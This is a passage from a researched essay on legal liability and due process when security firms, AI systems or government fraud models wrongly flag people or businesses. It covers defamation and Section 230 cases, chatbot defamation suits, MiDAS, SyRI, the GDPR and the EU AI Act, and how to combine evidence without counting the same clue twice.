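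Careful wording in a threat report may therefore not protect its publisher if readers reasonably take an indicator list as an accusation. Courts also sometimes put off deciding whether a statement is fact or opinion. In 2025 a California federal judge let a defamation claim proceed against the chief executive of Automattic, the owner of WordPress.com, who had called a rival's product "chopped up, hacked, butchered". According to Bloomberg Law's *WordPress Must Face Defamation, Fraud Claims in Trademark Suit* (2025), the judge said people could read the words as either.

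### Research as protected speech

Publishers of threat reports can usually argue that the reports are protected speech on a public issue, because they warn the public about danger. Many American states also have laws against "strategic lawsuits against public participation" (SLAPPs), which are lawsuits meant to silence critics. Under California's law, the defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech on a public issue. The claimant must then show a probability of winning, or the judge strikes out the claim and normally orders the claimant to pay the defendant's legal costs.

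This can end a case early. Loeb & Loeb's *OneTaste Incorporated v. Netflix Inc* (2025) describes a suit by the wellness company OneTaste over a documentary that it said falsely portrayed it as condoning abuse. Netflix argued that OneTaste couldn't show actual malice, and a California court struck out the suit.

Security researchers have good reason to want such protection. Techdirt describes how Appin, an Indian company that Reuters had accused of hacking for hire, got an Indian court to order Reuters to take down its investigation. The court later reversed the order, but other publications had already removed material under threat, and an article on the legal site Lawfare is still redacted. In the United States, the technology review site IPVM spent years defending articles that criticised a fever-detection device before the Ninth Circuit ruled in its favour. The Reporters Committee, a press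 freedom group, argues that strong anti-SLAPP laws help writers end baseless suits quickly. If researchers faced the expense of a long lawsuit for every group they named, they would probably name fewer real attackers.

But these laws can also defeat a good case, because the evidence of carelessness is usually in the publisher's files. Marin County Superior Court (2026) struck out a woman's claims against a community newspaper and refused her request to gather evidence first. An innocent company might similarly have to prove that a researcher ignored warning signs without first seeing the researcher's notes.

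Federal courts are somewhat easier on claimants, generally letting them gather evidence if the defendant disputes the facts rather than just the legal basis of the claim. *Defamation Litigation Roundup* (Schliep, 2025) covers *Gopher Media v. Melone*, a Ninth Circuit opinion on California's anti-SLAPP law. Under that ruling, a defendant who loses an anti-SLAPP motion must keep litigating in the trial court during any appeal, which the law firm Benesch says makes the motions less useful to defendants.

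### Immunity for filters

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, contains two relevant protections. The first shields online services from liability as publishers of what others wrote. A service that displays another firm's indicators unchanged can therefore try to rely on it, but the firm that wrote the list can't. Large platforms often use this protection. In April 2026 a federal judge dismissed a suit in which the influencers Andrew and Tristan Tate accused Meta of defaming them and objected to losing their accounts. Meta was immune as a digital publisher, according to Mealey's *Tate Brothers’ Lawsuit Against Meta For Social Media Bans Dismissed By Judge* (2026).

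The second part protects companies that supply the technical means to restrict access to "objectionable" material. The 2017 ruling in *Enigma* relied on this part. Fenwick's *Malwarebytes Obtains Section 230 Win* reports that the judge found no requirement that the vendor act in good faith. Under that reading, a vendor could have blocked a competitor out of spite without having to defend the decision in court.

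In 2019 the Ninth Circuit removed Section 230 immunity for blocking driven by "anticompetitive animus", a wish to harm a competitor. Goldman, a law professor who helped file a brief supporting Malwarebytes' appeal to the Supreme Court, calls this a terrible ruling in *As Expected, Malwarebytes Defeats Enigma’s Lawsuit Without Section 230’s Help*. Goldman is right that motive is hard to resolve early in a case. A competitor can allege spite in almost any dispute, and the vendor then has to pay for years of litigation even if its label was correct. In *This Case Keeps Wrecking Internet Law*, Goldman makes similar criticisms of the 2024 order but accepts that free trials of security software can scare people into upgrading by reporting more threats.

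The 2019 ruling offers little help to an innocent business that doesn't sell security software. A vendor that blocked a bakery's website by mistake would have no competitive motive, so it would probably still be immune from liability for the block, however careless it was. The business's strongest claim is often against whoever first wrote the accusation, even if blocks by other companies cause most of the damage.

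### Reports to the authorities and shared indicators

Statements made to police or in court proceedings are often privileged, meaning the accused cannot sue for defamation over them even if they are false. Without this privilege, people might be afraid to report crimes. But some people abuse it, so since 2021 California has not protected a police report if its author knew it was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

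A security firm that sends its evidence privately to the police has much stronger protection than one that publishes it on a blog. MLex's *Miller Mendel patent fraud defamation claim survives motion to dismiss in US* (2024) describes a software vendor that tried to use the privilege for court proceedings to protect statements on a website critical of a competitor. The judge rejected this defense because material on the open internet reaches people with no connection to the case.

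The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from liability when they share threat indicators with each other or the government for security purposes, if they meet the law's conditions. For example, they must remove personal information they know is not directly related to a threat. Supporters argue that companies would share less, and more slowly, if lawyers had to review every address. Critics object that companies that lose customers because they were wrongly listed have no say in the exchange, and that immunity gives the sender less reason to check.

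Congress let the law lapse at the end of September 2025, revived it that November until 30 January 2026, and later extended it to 30 September 2026. Companies that have shared indicators after that date need to check whether Congress renewed the law again, because their protection may depend on when they shared them.

The law was in force when Koi published its DarkSpectre report on 30 December 2025, but it may not help Koi. The law defines an indicator as information necessary to describe or identify a threat, and a domain with no connection to an attack arguably doesn't fit that definition. A judge could also treat the report's claims about a Chinese threat actor as ordinary speech rather than as shared indicators.

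### How much is a wrong listing worth?

In 2006 the American email marketer e360 Insight sued Spamhaus, a London-based organisation whose blocklists help email providers reject spam, for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus stopped defending the case in the American court, so e360 won by default without having to prove that it wasn't a spammer. The judge awarded it about $11.7 million.

The Seventh Circuit appeals court upheld the default judgment in 2007 but ordered a proper calculation of damages. e360 then repeatedly failed to hand over evidence on time, and its estimates of its losses ranged from millions of dollars to more than $100 million. The trial judge excluded much of its evidence and awarded $27,002, of which $1 was for defamation. In 2011 the Seventh Circuit cut the total to $3 because the judge had based the other $27,000 on revenue instead of lost profit.

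The e360 case shows that a claimant needs to prove lost profit rather than lost revenue. If a company's revenue fell from $100,000 a month to $40,000 after a block, but having fewer customers saved it $35,000 a month in costs, its loss is $25,000 a month, not $60,000. The company also has to separate customers who left because of the block from those who left for other reasons, and record when each vendor added and removed the label. Because e360 handled its case badly, the outcome doesn't show that wrong listings are harmless.

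A private report can carry more legal risk than a public one. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a Vermont building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. A teenage employee had mistaken the bankruptcy of one of the contractor's former workers for the contractor's own. The Supreme Court upheld $50,000 in compensatory damages and $300,000 in punitive damages without proof of actual malice, because the report wasn't a matter of public concern. A security firm that sells a list of suspected fraudsters to a few clients could face a similar argument, although it could reply that online crime is a matter of public concern.

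### Who is responsible when an AI writes the accusation?

An AI system can't be sued, so the claimant has to choose among the company that built it, the one that used it, and anyone who repeated the result. The most thorough American ruling concerns a developer. Lambert (2025), in *Defamation in the AI Age*, describes how a journalist, Fred Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and the chatbot wrongly told him that the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzling from a gun rights group. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for the company on three grounds:

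- No reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had given warnings and contradicted itself. Riehl didn't believe it, and confirmed within 90 minutes that it was false.
- Walters offered no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent. The judge also classed him as a public figure on this subject and found no actual malice, partly because OpenAI had worked hard to reduce false answers.
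- Walters admitted that the answer hadn't harmed him.

A published threat report differs on almost every point. Many people read it, and they expect the firm to have checked it. Some load its indicators straight into a firewall, without the scepticism Riehl showed. Lambert lists several questions the ruling leaves open, including what happens if readers believe an answer, others repeat it, or the developer ignores a complaint. The ruling also comes from one trial court and doesn't bind judges elsewhere.

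A developer such as OpenAI could cite its warnings as evidence of care, but a security firm that had read them and still published an unchecked answer would find it harder to claim that it took reasonable care. To prove actual malice, a claimant would need more evidence, such as a message in which an analyst doubted the finding.

Other cases haven't yet answered these questions. Microsoft's Bing confused the technologist Jeffery Battle with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, and told a user that the technologist had gone to prison for conspiring to wage war on the United States. He sued for $25 million, but the judge sent the dispute to private arbitration. In October 2025, Lambert found no sign that the arbitration had finished. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in March 2025 after its AI summary wrongly stated that the state's attorney general was suing the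 company. Wolf River says customers left after seeing this, so it may be able to show the harm that Walters couldn't. In October 2025, the two sides were still arguing over whether the case belonged in state or federal court. The activist Robby Starbuck settled with Meta four months after suing, so there was no ruling on his claim.

A German court has ruled more directly on a company that publishes automated findings. A business information site automatically collected official notices and matched them to companies, and it wrongly reported that the authorities were about to delete a company from the commercial register for having no assets. In February 2024 the regional court in Kiel held the site's operator responsible and ordered it not to repeat the claim. The operator was responsible even though software had made the match without human involvement, because it had chosen to use the software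 and presented the result as its own information.

The case differed from an American defamation suit because German law lets a company demand that a publisher stop a false statement without proving fault. An American claimant generally has to prove fault and usually gets money rather than a correction. The German remedy would suit many wrongly listed companies better, because they most need the entry removed. It also avoids a long argument over whether a person or a program made the mistake. But an order against one site doesn't remove the copies held by others.

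### How strong is MeetingTV's case?

MeetingTV is seeking both compensatory and punitive damages over the DarkSpectre report, according to Asokan. Nobody has reported a ruling on the motions to dismiss from Koi and Palo Alto Networks.

The defendants first argue that Koi never accused MeetingTV. Palo Alto Networks says the report offered a broader analysis of internet infrastructure and didn't allege crime or deliberate collaboration with hackers, according to CTech. An indicator can be just a trace that an analyst saw during an investigation, and security professionals know that lists of indicators sometimes include innocent domains.

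The wording of Koi's report weakens this argument. Koi's correction identifies the withdrawn domain as meetingtv.us, so press reports that named zoomcorder.com were probably wrong. In the report, Koi explained that DarkSpectre ran legitimate-looking websites as the clean side of its operation, and put two of them on the same indicator list as meetingtv.us. A reader could easily conclude that another ordinary-looking site on the list also belonged to the group. The current list has no warning that it may include bystanders. Koi's correction also denies that the domain is connected to the threat actor "in any way", which suggests that Koi knew readers had seen a connection.

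The second argument is that security research needs protection for honest mistakes. Palo Alto Networks wrote that Koi's research concerned "safety and security online", was free for anyone to read, and was "not competitive mudslinging". Public access helps the defence, since *Greenmoss* gave less protection to a confidential report on a private matter. MeetingTV might reply that the report was also advertising, because it ended by promoting Koi's analysis platform, Wings, and inviting readers to book a demonstration. In *Enigma*, the "Upgrade Now" button beside Malwarebytes's labels helped make them commercial speech. That comparison is limited, though, because Malwarebytes was criticising a competitor and MeetingTV doesn't compete with Koi.

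I think fault will be the hardest part to prove. In the complaint, as quoted by TechRadar, MeetingTV blames Koi's "unsupervised reliance" on Wings. If MeetingTV counts as a private figure, it can argue that a reasonable researcher would have checked what the domain was doing in the code, or asked its owner, before publishing. For punitive damages, it would probably need evidence that somebody at Koi doubted the link. Koi's correction after 44 days doesn't show that. SC Media mentions an email from MeetingTV's chief executive to Palo Alto Networks' chief executive, but it shows only what the company learned later.

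The email could matter more to the blocks that Palo Alto Networks' own products allegedly still impose. But those blocks are filtering decisions, so Section 230 may protect them even though it doesn't protect the report that Koi wrote.

To prove harm, MeetingTV would need financial records showing its lost profit. It would also need the dates when vendors applied their labels, to show that Koi's report caused the blocks. If the judge dismisses the case before the two sides exchange evidence, the public may never learn how the domain got onto the list.

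## What notice, reasons and hearing is a flagged person owed?

A successful defamation suit compensates a person for harm that has already happened. Other laws give a flagged person notice, reasons and a chance to reply, and aim to prevent a mistaken flag from leading to a sanction or to get the sanction reversed quickly.

In the United States, a flagged person's rights to notice, reasons and a hearing depend mainly on whether a government or a private company acted. The Constitution's due process clauses bind governments, so they restrict an unemployment agency that takes someone's tax refund but not a bank that freezes an account. The bank's customer has only the rights given by the contract and specific statutes. European data protection law covers both government agencies and companies.

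### The American test for government decisions

American courts generally use a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). In 1972 a state agency wrote to George Eldridge, who received disability benefits, to say it thought his disability had ended. It gave its reasons and invited him to send more evidence. He disagreed in writing, and the agency stopped his benefits. Eldridge argued that he should have had a hearing like a trial first, as the Court had required before a state stopped welfare payments in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970).

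He lost. The Court weighed three factors:

- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to get it wrong, and how much an extra safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

On the first, the Court thought disabled workers were less likely than welfare recipients to be left with nothing, although an appeal could take more than a year. On the second, it noted the decisions rested mostly on medical reports, which are easy to assess on paper. On the third, it reasoned that money spent on hearings might leave less for deserving claimants.

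Governments can cite *Mathews* to argue that they needn't hold a hearing before acting. But Eldridge had received reasons and a summary of the evidence before his payments stopped, and his representative could read the whole file. The Court described the essence of due process as "notice of the case against him and opportunity to meet it". Michigan's questionnaires didn't explain why the agency suspected fraud, so they gave people much less than Eldridge got.

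The second and third factors can be written as a rough formula. If a safeguard prevents a share d of wrong findings per case, each wrong finding costs an innocent person L, and the safeguard costs C per case, it is worth having when:

d × L > C

Suppose a wrong fraud finding costs a claimant $5,000, and a check by an investigator prevents 10 wrong findings in every 100 cases. The check is worth up to $500 per case. Judges don't do this calculation, and the loss is hard to put in dollars when someone loses a home. But it shows why a safeguard that would be wasteful in an accurate system can be worth its cost in an inaccurate one.

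Error rates are hard to measure. The two sides in *Mathews* quoted reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%. The high figure covered only people who had pursued an appeal to a late stage, while the low one covered all benefit terminations and left out errors the agency had corrected quickly. The Court gave these statistics limited weight and judged the procedure by how it worked in most cases rather than in rare exceptions. That approach may help people challenging an automated system, because one bad rule can make the same mistake in thousands of cases.

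### MiDAS in the federal courts

Patti Jo Cahoo and four other claimants sued officials of Michigan's unemployment agency over MiDAS, which made fraud findings automatically. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the *Mathews* factors and let their due process claim go ahead. The claimants had a lot to lose, the alleged 93% error rate made mistakes very likely, and the state's wish to save money didn't outweigh the need for notice.

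The officials replied that claimants could have appealed. The Sixth Circuit rejected this argument partly because the complaint alleged that most claimants learned of the finding only after the 30 days for an appeal had run out. The complaint also cited an audit that found the agency had answered none of the last 50,000 calls to its help line. The court did dismiss two other claims, for unequal treatment and unlawful seizure.

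At that early stage, the judges had to assume the allegations were true, but the evidence gathered later was less favourable to the claimants. The trial judge refused to let them sue on behalf of everyone affected, which left four people with individual claims. None of the four had been drawing benefits when MiDAS flagged them. Months or years later, the state took their refunds or wages, or denied them new benefits.

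That timing decided the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The judges ruled two to one that the two remaining agency supervisors had qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was unlawful. The majority found earlier cases against cutting off current benefits without a hearing, but none about collecting old payments after a notice and a chance to appeal. The majority didn't decide whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional.

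The majority thought it made no sense to let a computer make fraud findings that depend on a person's intent, but said it would have ruled the same way if staff had done all the work. Judge Alice Batchelder, dissenting, argued that the harm occurred when the agency issued the finding, so the agency had to give notice and a hearing first. She would have let a jury decide whether the questionnaires told people what the agency accused them of.

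The majority and Batchelder disagree about when a flag becomes a sanction. The majority treats a fraud finding as an internal red flag until the state takes something. This gives agencies a reason to spend little on checking accusations before sending them out and to wait to see who objects, which works badly for anyone who never sees the notice. Batchelder's view would make agencies check more cases before accusing anyone, which would cost more.

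The claimants also complained that some notices had gone to old addresses and come back undelivered. The Sixth Circuit thought this argument had some support in earlier cases, but nobody had shown that the two supervisors were responsible for delivery. When officials and contractors each handle one part of an automated system, it can be hard to find a person who is legally responsible for the result. Claims against two of the contractors were still pending when the court ruled.

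### MiDAS in the Michigan courts

A parallel lawsuit against the agency itself, under Michigan's constitution, did better. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman in December 2014. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. He sued on 9 September. Three weeks later, the agency declared its findings "null and void" and later returned the money.

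In a 4–3 decision, the Michigan Supreme Court held for the first time that people can claim damages from the state for violations of the state constitution if no other adequate remedy exists. Two of the dissenting judges argued that the ruling violated the separation of powers because the constitution lets only the legislature create a right to sue for damages. The $20 million settlement came three months later.

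Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022) reported that about 40,000 people could now sue, but only about 3,000 shared the settlement, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). The state's highest court had already reduced the number eligible in 2019, when it ruled that people had to act within six months of the state first taking their property. This saved Bauserman's claim, because the agency had argued that the six months began with the earlier fraud finding, but it defeated the claim of another plaintiff, Karl Williams. Six months is a short time for someone who must first find out why a refund is missing and then learn that thousands of others had the same problem.

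Delay can also block a claim. Alabama required unemployed people to finish the state's own claims process before suing in state court, even over delays in that process. The US Supreme Court rejected this rule 5–4. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes that Justice Brett Kavanaugh called the rule a "catch-22" and that the Court did not decide whether the delays were unlawful.

### What American companies owe

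The main American law on private files about people is the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. It covers consumer reporting agencies, which are companies that collect information about people and supply it to others who make decisions about credit, insurance, jobs and similar matters. These agencies must follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". In the TransUnion case, the jury found that the company broke this duty by matching people to terrorists' names without checking birth dates.

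A company that turns someone down because of a report must tell them so, name the agency that supplied it, and explain that they can get a free copy and dispute it. If they dispute an entry, the agency generally has 30 days to investigate for free, and must correct or delete whatever it can't verify.

Many fraud scores fall outside the Act:

- **A bank's own score.** The Act excludes reports based only on a company's own dealings with the customer. A bank that scores its customers' payments and keeps the result to itself isn't a reporting agency.
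- **Scores on businesses.** The Act protects consumers, so a shop on Mastercard's list of terminated merchants can't usually rely on it.
- **Investigation tools sold for other purposes.** In *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters* (2019), a man had lost a job offer after a search tool wrongly linked him to a theft conviction. A federal appeals court ruled that the company wasn't a reporting agency, because it had not intended to supply reports for job decisions and had told its customers not to use the tool that way.

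A customer's rights can therefore depend on where the suspicion came from. If a bank refuses to open an account because of a report from ChexSystems, an agency that collects banks' records of closed accounts, the applicant can see the entry and dispute it. If the same bank closes an existing account because of its own fraud score, the customer has no such right.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit, and "you did not reach our qualifying score" isn't specific enough. But the rules generally don't treat a card declined at the till as a refusal of credit, so the shopper gets no explanation. In December 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed bringing more data brokers under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but it withdrew the proposal in May 2025.

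### Secret risk models in the Netherlands

A Dutch court has ruled directly on whether a government can keep its fraud model secret. The case concerned SyRI (System Risk Indication), which was separate from the childcare benefit model. SyRI let authorities combine up to 17 categories of data, such as taxes, debts, housing and benefits, and produce reports on people who might be committing fraud. The authorities didn't have to tell those people about the reports.

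In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI because it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights. The government had refused to disclose the model and its risk indicators, arguing that people could adjust their behaviour if they knew them. The judges therefore couldn't check what the system did or whether it discriminated against poor neighbourhoods, where the authorities had used it. The government didn't appeal.

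The court accepted that fighting benefit fraud is a legitimate aim and that governments may use new technology for it. But the government had to justify SyRI's intrusion on people's privacy, and it lost because it withheld the information the court needed to assess that justification. The court didn't find that SyRI made many mistakes, since nobody outside the government could tell how many it made.

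### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers private companies. Article 22 generally prohibits organisations from making decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, made with explicit consent, or authorised by law. The preamble gives fraud prevention as an example of a purpose for which a law may authorise such decisions. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can ask for human intervention, give their side, and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

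An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "confirm". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected such a defence in April 2023, in a case brought by drivers whom Uber had removed from its app after software detected signs of fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found no proof that the review was much more than a symbolic act. It ordered Uber to explain the decisions, despite Uber's claim that the information was a trade secret.

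Another way around Article 22 is for one company to calculate a score and another to make the decision. SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, calculated a score for a woman whom a lender then turned down. SCHUFA refused to tell her how it had weighed her data, and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

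The same reasoning should cover a fraud score that a vendor sells to banks, at least when the banks almost always follow it. It is less clear whether the reasoning applies when a bank combines the score with a dozen other signals and has a person review some cases. National courts have to decide this case by case, and a customer who doesn't know how the bank used the score will find it hard to argue that the reasoning applies.

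An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. Giving her the algorithm would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be, for instance that she would have passed with two more years at the same address.

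If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see. The EU's Court of Justice rejected an Austrian law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Member states can still limit access rights by law to prevent or investigate crime, so someone flagged for fraud may get a less detailed explanation than someone refused credit.

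The GDPR protects living people, not companies, so a business whose domain is on a European blocklist can't use Article 22, even if no human looked at the listing. The EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give reasons when they remove or restrict a customer's content, but a security product that blocks a site on its users' computers probably isn't hosting that site.

### What the EU's AI Act adds

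The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest everyday duties on "high-risk" systems, many of which it lists in Annex III. Their makers must meet standards for data quality, accuracy and human oversight, and the organisations that use them must tell the people affected. Annex III includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

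A bank's credit model is therefore high-risk, and its fraud model generally isn't. The exception is sensible because fraudsters change tactics quickly, and a slow compliance process for each new model could leave customers unprotected. But it doesn't reflect the harm of a wrong fraud flag, which may cut someone off from their salary, whereas a low credit score may make a loan more expensive. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies to fraud models, so people who are flagged keep some protection.

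Annex III also lists AI systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim them. The fraud exception doesn't cover these systems because it is in the entry on credit. A model that only picks claimants for a manual check, like the Dutch childcare model, is a harder case, because an authority could argue that the model selects people for review without evaluating their eligibility.

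The Act's preamble also excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so the Act would probably not cover a European copy of MiDAS or a simple comparison of flight lists with benefit claims. Article 22 of the GDPR does not exclude such software, because it applies to any automated processing of personal data.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. It moved the start of the rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Reed Smith notes that Annex III itself is unchanged, so the fraud exception remains.

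Article 86 of the Act lets a person ask for an explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system, including the system's role and the main elements of the decision. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, written before the amendment, gives its starting date as 2 August 2026. The current version of *Article 113* delays the rules defining high-risk systems until December 2027. Article 86 may therefore be in force but have nothing to apply to until then, so a claimant who wants an explanation sooner should rely on the GDPR.

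### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but changed this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations there can generally make significant decisions by automated means as long as they tell people about the decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity.

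For fraud checks, the main change is that a company no longer needs one of the narrow exceptions before it can automate a significant decision. It can go ahead, and the person has to object afterwards. Supporters argue that honest customers get faster decisions and that the safeguards were always the useful part. But a safeguard that depends on objecting protects only people who notice and understand the decision, a weakness that Michigan's appeal process shared.

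The new rules define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". HMRC would say its child benefit suspensions fall outside the rules because its staff decided each one. It is debatable whether that involvement was meaningful, because the staff had dropped the payroll check, which was their best way to check whether the flight data were right.

### Does explaining a flag teach fraudsters?

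Banks and agencies usually defend secrecy by arguing that explanations help the guilty avoid detection. If a bank tells customers that it reviews anyone who makes ten transfers in an hour, fraudsters will soon make nine. The argument is strongest for simple limits like this one, and for organised criminals who make many attempts and share what they learn. These criminals already learn something from each refused payment, but they would learn faster from a written explanation.

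It is weaker for other kinds of information. The table uses invented messages about a parent whose child benefit has stopped.

| What the agency says | What an honest parent can do | What a fraudster learns |
|---|---|---|
| "We have stopped your payments" | Complain, without knowing what to answer | That a check exists |
| "We have no record of your return from Vienna in May" | Send proof of the journey home | That the agency sees some travel records |
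| "We query absences of more than a set number of days" | Little more than with the second message | How long to stay away |
| The full model, with every weight | Very little | How to avoid a flag |

The second message is nearly as useful to an honest parent as all the others combined, and reveals much less than the last two. An agency can therefore usually disclose the facts it relied on about the person while keeping its thresholds and weights secret. Sometimes, though, the facts reveal part of the method. If a bank tells a customer that it froze the account because of ten transfers in an hour, the customer also learns that the bank counts transfers.

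The case for secrecy also depends on precision, the share of flags that are correct. At HMRC, 59 of every 100 people whose payments stopped turned out to be eligible, so most explanations would have gone to people who could use them to clear their names. If 99% of flags were correct, nearly all explanations would go to fraudsters. An institution that wants to keep its reasons secret should therefore have to show that its flags are usually right. Precision isn't the only consideration, though, because one criminal who learns a rule can teach it to hundreds of others.

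#### The gist of the evidence

Courts have required partial disclosure in national security cases, where much more is at stake than in fraud cases. In 2009 Britain's highest court heard the cases of terrorism suspects placed under curfews and other restrictions because of secret evidence. It ruled that the government had to tell each suspect enough about the allegations to answer them, even if the sources stayed secret. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court in Washington held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it before the president forced it to sell its wind farms near a US Navy site.

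If governments can give the gist of a national security case, banks and benefit agencies can probably give the gist of why they flagged a payment. The gist has to be specific enough for the customer to rebut. "Unusual activity on your account" is too vague because it applies to almost every flag.

#### A second reviewer

If even the gist of the evidence would reveal too much, someone independent could review all of it on the flagged person's behalf. The EU court took this approach to trade secrets, with a judge or data protection authority as the reviewer.

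Review by a colleague at the same bank is a weaker substitute. In Microsoft's experiment with phishing emails, professional reviewers failed to correct roughly half of the wrong accusations. A second reviewer who sees the same screen as the first will often make the same mistake. Review is likely to work better if the reviewer also has the flagged person's reply and can overturn the flag without a manager's approval, which Michigan's examiners couldn't do.

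#### A deadline for release

A deadline requires the institution to justify a freeze within a fixed time or end it, so unresolved cases are eventually decided in the customer's favour. Setting one does not reveal how the detector works. Without a deadline, a bank loses little by leaving a case open, as happened to the precious-metals dealer who was still waiting after 18 months.

British law already limits how long a suspicious payment can be held. Since October 2024, banks with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud can hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days to investigate. They must tell the customer about the delay, the reason, and what information would help, unless that would be unlawful. When a bank reports a transaction as suspected money laundering, the authorities have seven working days to object. If they object, they have another 31 days to act, and they need a judge's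 approval to extend the freeze further.

If a bank can't finish its checks before a deadline, it may have to release stolen money that nobody will recover, so banks need a way to ask for more time in complicated cases. A bank might also meet the deadline by deciding against the customer without investigating further. The outcome when a deadline is missed therefore matters more than the number of days allowed. MiDAS also had a deadline, but it applied to the claimant, who lost by default if they missed it.

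## How should confidence in an accusation be worked out?

A deadline forces an institution to decide, but it doesn't determine how confident the institution should be. Analysts seldom have one decisive clue, so they usually have to combine several weak ones.

### Multiplying the odds

The standard way to combine clues is Bayesian updating, which starts with odds based on the base rate. If a certain group carried out one in five comparable attacks, the odds that it is behind a new one are 1 to 4, or 0.25. The analyst then multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio for each clue, which is the chance of seeing the clue if the group is responsible divided by the chance of seeing it if somebody else is. The figures below are invented.

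| Clue | Chance if the group did it | Chance if somebody else did | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attackers rented a server from a certain hosting company | 60% | 30% | 2 |
| They worked office hours in the group's time zone | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| The victim is in an industry the group targets | 48% | 40% | 1.2 |

odds = 0.25 × 2 × 1.5 × 1.2 = 0.9

probability = 0.9 / (1 + 0.9) ≈ 47%

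All three clues point to the group, but somebody else is still slightly more likely to have done it. If the starting odds were 1 to 9, the same clues would give only a 29% chance that the group did it.

A clue's likelihood ratio depends on who else might be responsible. Koi's evidence for DarkSpectre included comments in Chinese and servers on Alibaba Cloud. These clues favour a Chinese operator over a Russian one, but they do little to distinguish one Chinese group from another. Clues can also share a cause. The attackers' working hours and the language of their code comments both depend on where they live, so multiplying the ratios as if the clues were independent overstates the strength of the evidence.

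*ARCANE* (2026) applies this kind of updating automatically. It starts every known actor at the same probability and gives less weight to matches with older attacks, because groups change their tools and servers. Like other models limited to known groups, its output can never be a new group or an innocent party.

### Counting one clue twice

Suppose two reports mention the hosting company, and the analyst multiplies the odds by 2 for each. The second multiplication raises the odds to 1.8 and the probability from 47% to 64%. If the second report only copied the first, this multiplication is a mistake. A copy would exist whether or not the group was responsible, so its likelihood ratio is 1. If the second firm also did some checks of its own, the right ratio is somewhere between 1 and 2.

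*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) defines double counting as combining two pieces of evidence that rest on dependent observations. *Confidence Assertions in Cyber-Security for an Information-Sharing Environment* (2021) describes turning each report's confidence into odds, so 75% becomes 3 to 1. If the starting odds are even, two independent reports at 75% give odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. If one report copied the other, the combined confidence is still 75%.

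Threat feeds make it easy to count the same evidence more than once because they pass on conclusions without the observations behind them. Products with different names may also rely on the same technology. *MalDICT* (2023) found 11 antivirus products that used BitDefender's engine to varying degrees, so detections by all 11 could reflect little more than one company's judgement. For similar reasons, Choo and colleagues warn against measuring how malicious a website is by the number of scanners that flag it.

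*A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites research by Bouwman and colleagues, who had full access to two leading vendors' paid feeds and found an overlap of only 2.5 to 4.0% on the threat actors the vendors tracked. Wholesale copying between the two is therefore unlikely, but one can also seldom confirm what the other reports.

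To check whether sources are independent, an analyst can trace each report back to whoever first saw the evidence. Unit 42 says it traces news articles back to the original technical report whenever possible. The analyst can then ask what each source observed directly, such as its own copy of the malware or its own customers' logs.

If a source doesn't say where its information came from, indirect signs can suggest copying. Researchers cited in *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* identified five groups of closely related antivirus engines by comparing when they changed their verdicts. *MalDICT* compared the format of products' labels, then checked public information about who owned or licensed each product. A shared mistake, such as the same misspelled domain, is even better evidence of copying, because two independent investigators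 would rarely make the same one. Together, reports with no traceable origin should count as one report at most.

### Testing the innocent explanation

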